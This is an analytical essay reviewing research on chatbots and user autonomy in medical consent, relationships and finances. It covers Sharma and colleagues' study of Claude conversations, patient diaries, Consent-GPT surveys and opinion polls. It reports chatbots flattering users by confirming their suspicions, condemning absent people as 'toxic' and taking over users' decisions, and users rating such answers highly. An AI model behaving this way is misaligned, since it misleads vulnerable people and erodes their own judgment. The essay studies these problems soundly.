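| Value judgments | Replace the user's moral judgment with the chatbot's | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | None found |
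| Actions | Replace the user's own decisions on matters that involve values | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential harm from actual harm. They give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what he understands about his health, but whether this harms him depends on how she acts. They counted harm as actual only when the transcript contained a sign of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. The count leaves out people who never noticed the harm or never came back to mention it, so the true rates are probably higher.

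Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. Some of those users may lack the capacity to weigh a major decision that day, and Sharma and colleagues think their immediate safety should then come before their independence.

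The risk was higher in personal conversations. Counting both moderate and severe cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one kind of potential harm, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone seeking advice on surgery or a marriage.

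The "severe" rating is also a misleading guide to how much harm a conversation could do. The instructions for rating conversations include an invented patient with stage 3 cancer who gives up chemotherapy for coffee enemas and vitamin C, while the chatbot repeatedly encourages him to trust his intuition. They classify this as moderate, because a severe rating requires something like confirmed delusions or fabricated information. A conversation that could lead to someone's death may therefore not count towards the figure of fewer than one in a thousand.

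A small AI model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. Sharma and colleagues checked its grades against one person's labels for 50 conversations. The two agreed exactly 74% of the time and differed by at most one level 96% of the time. This agreement is reasonable, but it can't establish how often something very rare occurs. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly graded just one conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, such mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe cases it reported. It could also miss real cases, and in a test, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Comparisons between topics are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

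### "Tell me what to do"

Sharma and colleagues had AI models summarise groups of similar conversations, so that nobody had to read private messages. In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the chatbot agreed with suspicions that users asked it to confirm more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. The users then built further suspicions on its answers.

Users who let the chatbot make value judgments for them asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The chatbot called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story and told users to leave or block them, and users rarely objected.

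Users who let the chatbot direct their actions wanted decisions, plans or exact words. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some had the chatbot write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before sending. Others asked what to do before almost every daily activity, including whether to shower or eat first. Relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers, while medical and legal decisions came up less often. Some people sent the chatbot's messages to a relative or former partner, regretted it at once and wrote, "It wasn't me."

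Informed consent allows such requests, but in these conversations the chatbot often gave a verdict without first asking what mattered to the user, a question Emanuel and Emanuel's interpretive doctor would ask.

The measure does not distinguish well between good and bad recommendations. Repeatedly asking "what should I do" counts towards moderate potential for distorted actions, even if every answer is balanced and fits the user's values. The measure can also miss a one-sided answer to someone who asked only for facts, as can the count of manipulative cues in the DeepMind study.

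### Why riskier conversations got better ratings

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of potential harm.

Sharma and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training on ratings may be flawed because, in the moment, people approve of answers that do not serve them in the long run. Or people may have a lasting wish to defer, in which case the ratings reflect something they want.

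The results for beliefs fit the first explanation better. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief also received above-average ratings, probably because the users hadn't noticed the error. A wish to defer cannot explain these ratings, since someone who wants a chatbot to make his decisions still doesn't want it to mislead him about the facts.

The evidence about actions is less clear. Ratings were far below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that conflicted with their values. These ratings may not show that approval fades once people see the results, because the raters identified many of these cases by looking for regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. Many other users asked outright for someone to decide for them, and some may have had good reason to be glad of it. Researchers could find out by asking the same people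 a few weeks later whether they still wanted the chatbot to have made the choice. If they did, and had known what they were giving up, their deference would resemble a valid waiver.

A further experiment tested whether training rewards disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a judgment or confirm a doubtful claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and a reward model picked the best from larger and larger samples of them. The share of disempowering answers among those picked hardly changed as the samples grew, which suggests that the reward model neither favoured nor opposed them.

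Training with this reward model would therefore neither cause nor fix the problem. This supports the first explanation only in the weak sense that training fails to correct the behaviour. The result also depends on what counts as disempowering, which here included directly answering a user who asked for a value judgment. By that standard, Emanuel and Emanuel's deliberative doctor would have been disempowering. The grading model was also inconsistent, and sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added that the user knew best.

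The comparison of ratings has a further limit: nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer.

The share of rated conversations with potential for harm also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to them. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, making personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

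### Patients between a chatbot and their doctors

Diaries can show how a chatbot's role develops over an illness, which individual transcripts cannot. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks, with conditions ranging from migraine and broken legs to cancer. The patients kept diaries of what they asked chatbots and doctors, and gave interviews at the end. Of 587 diary entries about a consultation, 478 involved only a chatbot, 29 only a doctor and 80 both.

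Patients typically relied on doctors for diagnoses and treatment plans, and used chatbots to explain both and turn the plans into daily routines. They also used chatbots to prepare for their short appointments. Eighteen of the 25 patients said a chatbot had helped them describe their symptoms clearly.

The preparation gave some patients more say in their treatment. A woman with thyroid cancer compared three kinds of surgery with a chatbot before choosing one. Another woman, who had a uterine condition, was told by her doctor that she had to schedule surgery that day or lose the hospital bed. She decided to think it over first and discuss it with a chatbot and her family. Waiting relieved some of the pressure on her to consent, though she might also have lost the bed.

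Patients also began to check their doctors' advice against the chatbot's. They trusted the doctor more when the advice matched, but when it differed they compared the reasons and sometimes challenged the doctor. One woman's doctor recommended a course of light and ozone therapy for vaginitis. According to a chatbot, one seven-day round was enough and more could cause damage, so she decided to refuse any further rounds that month. Her doctor later agreed that this was a reasonable option.

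In that case a doctor reviewed the chatbot's advice, but patients often can't judge it themselves. Cao and colleagues call this new position "fragile agency", meaning that patients have more power to act, but that power may rest on wrong information. A chatbot can also influence the doctor through the patient. One woman with an ear problem learned the typical signs of an infection from a chatbot and began to diagnose herself. Her doctor asked whether she was sure she had heard a popping sound. When she said yes, he examined her again and confirmed the infection. If the chatbot had suggested the wrong condition, she might have stressed the wrong symptoms.

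The diaries show how such shifts happen but not how common they are. All the patients had used chatbots for health before, 21 were women, and their average age was 25. Cao and colleagues dropped ten others whose entries were too short or irrelevant, which may have removed people who found chatbots less useful. They paid $1.50 for each entry that reported a consultation and nothing for days without one, so patients had a small incentive to ask more questions. The study did not measure whether the patients' decisions turned out better.

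### Whether people accept consent taken by a chatbot

These patients chose to use a chatbot alongside their doctors. A hospital might instead use a chatbot for part of the formal consent process, as in the Consent-GPT proposal. Allen and colleagues asked 269 people about such a case. Among those who read that a junior doctor had sought the patient's consent to surgery, 95.6% considered the consent valid, compared with 80.6% of those who read that a chatbot had sought it.

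*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) repeated the comparison with 376 people in the United Kingdom and added the operating surgeon as another adviser. Everyone read the same conversation with Robin, a patient about to have a diseased gallbladder removed. Only the adviser's identity and the setting differed. The doctors spoke to Robin for ten minutes on the morning of the operation, while the chatbot was available for two weeks beforehand. In every version, the surgeon checked the consent before operating.

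| | Chatbot | Junior doctor | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 87.6% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 59.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| Robin may sue over a complication that the adviser had mentioned* | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Robin may sue over a complication that the adviser had not mentioned* | 81 | 71 | 75 |

*Median agreement, from 0 to 100.

The gap in satisfaction is much wider than the gap in validity. Many people evidently thought a chatbot could obtain valid consent but would not want to go through the process themselves. When people judged a lawsuit, disclosure mattered far more than the adviser's identity. This is close to the legal view that patients must hear about material risks.

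GPT-4 wrote the entire conversation, including the lines that participants attributed to the surgeon, so worse explanations cannot account for the chatbot's lower marks. Participants may have marked it down because it lacked a human presence, or because they doubted its accuracy; they rated their trust in medical advice from doctors at 8.4 out of 10 and from specialised AI at 4.1.

Public opinion is nevertheless weak evidence about whether consent is valid. Almost all participants accepted a ten-minute talk on the day of surgery, although professional guidance says the consent process should begin well in advance so that patients have time to decide. Participants also knew from the transcript that the chatbot had explained the operation properly, which a real patient could not assume. Robin, like Jane in the original proposal, already wanted the operation, so the study did not test advice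 on whether to have it.

### Use, trust and the wish for a recommendation

Many people consult chatbots without waiting for hospitals to offer them. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults and found that 32% had used AI for information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year, while 80% had asked a health professional. Estimates depend on the question asked. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about two in ten said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Use is clearly growing. In a later KFF (2026) poll, 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

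Most users look for information, but many also want help with a decision. In the first KFF poll, 29% of adults had used AI for their physical health. The table shows what they used it for.

| Use of AI for physical health in the past year | Share of all adults | Approximate share of these users |
|---|---|---|
| Look up symptoms or conditions | 27% | 93% |
| Explain tests, results or diagnoses | 19% | 66% |
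| Understand and compare treatments | 19% | 66% |
| Help decide whether to seek care | 16% | 55% |

People who compare treatments are not necessarily asking which one to choose, so the poll does not show how many want a recommendation. A survey by the bank TD, reported in American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, found that 55% of consumers would rather wait longer for a recommendation than get one from AI alone, while 30% preferred the faster AI version. This suggests that many people want a recommendation with a human involved. But the question did not offer the option of information without a recommendation, and a bank benefits from finding that customers want its staff.

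KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Good experiences may have built this trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to try it. In KFF's later poll, 69% of monthly users were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI. Experiments give reason to doubt that confidence, since people who used chatbots to work through medical scenarios often overlooked the right answer on the screen.

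People are warier about money. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,075 adults, conducted with the financial firm Edward Jones. About one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI. Among all adults, about three in ten had at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, but only 3% had a great deal. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, published by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, notes that the FCA does not regulate general-purpose AI tools, although a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit.

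Some figures on financial harm are hard to believe. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. If about one advice-seeker in five uses AI, nearly every user would have lost money. The surveys may have covered different groups or periods, and Pearl.com's figure does not count people who gained from the advice or show how much those who lost money would have lost without it.

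People's stated trust also does not reliably predict whom they consult. About eight in ten adults in the Gallup survey had at least some confidence in financial advisers, but only a third of those seeking advice had used one. Morga points to cost as an obstacle for younger people. Similarly, KFF found that 41% of people using AI for health had uploaded personal medical information to an AI tool, and 65% of those who had were worried about its privacy.

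People who shared their health records with an AI system may have decided that the help was worth the risk, or they may have had few alternatives. Among people with household incomes below $40,000 who used AI for health questions, 32% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a doctor. A company should not treat the sharing of records as proof that users freely accepted whatever it does with them.
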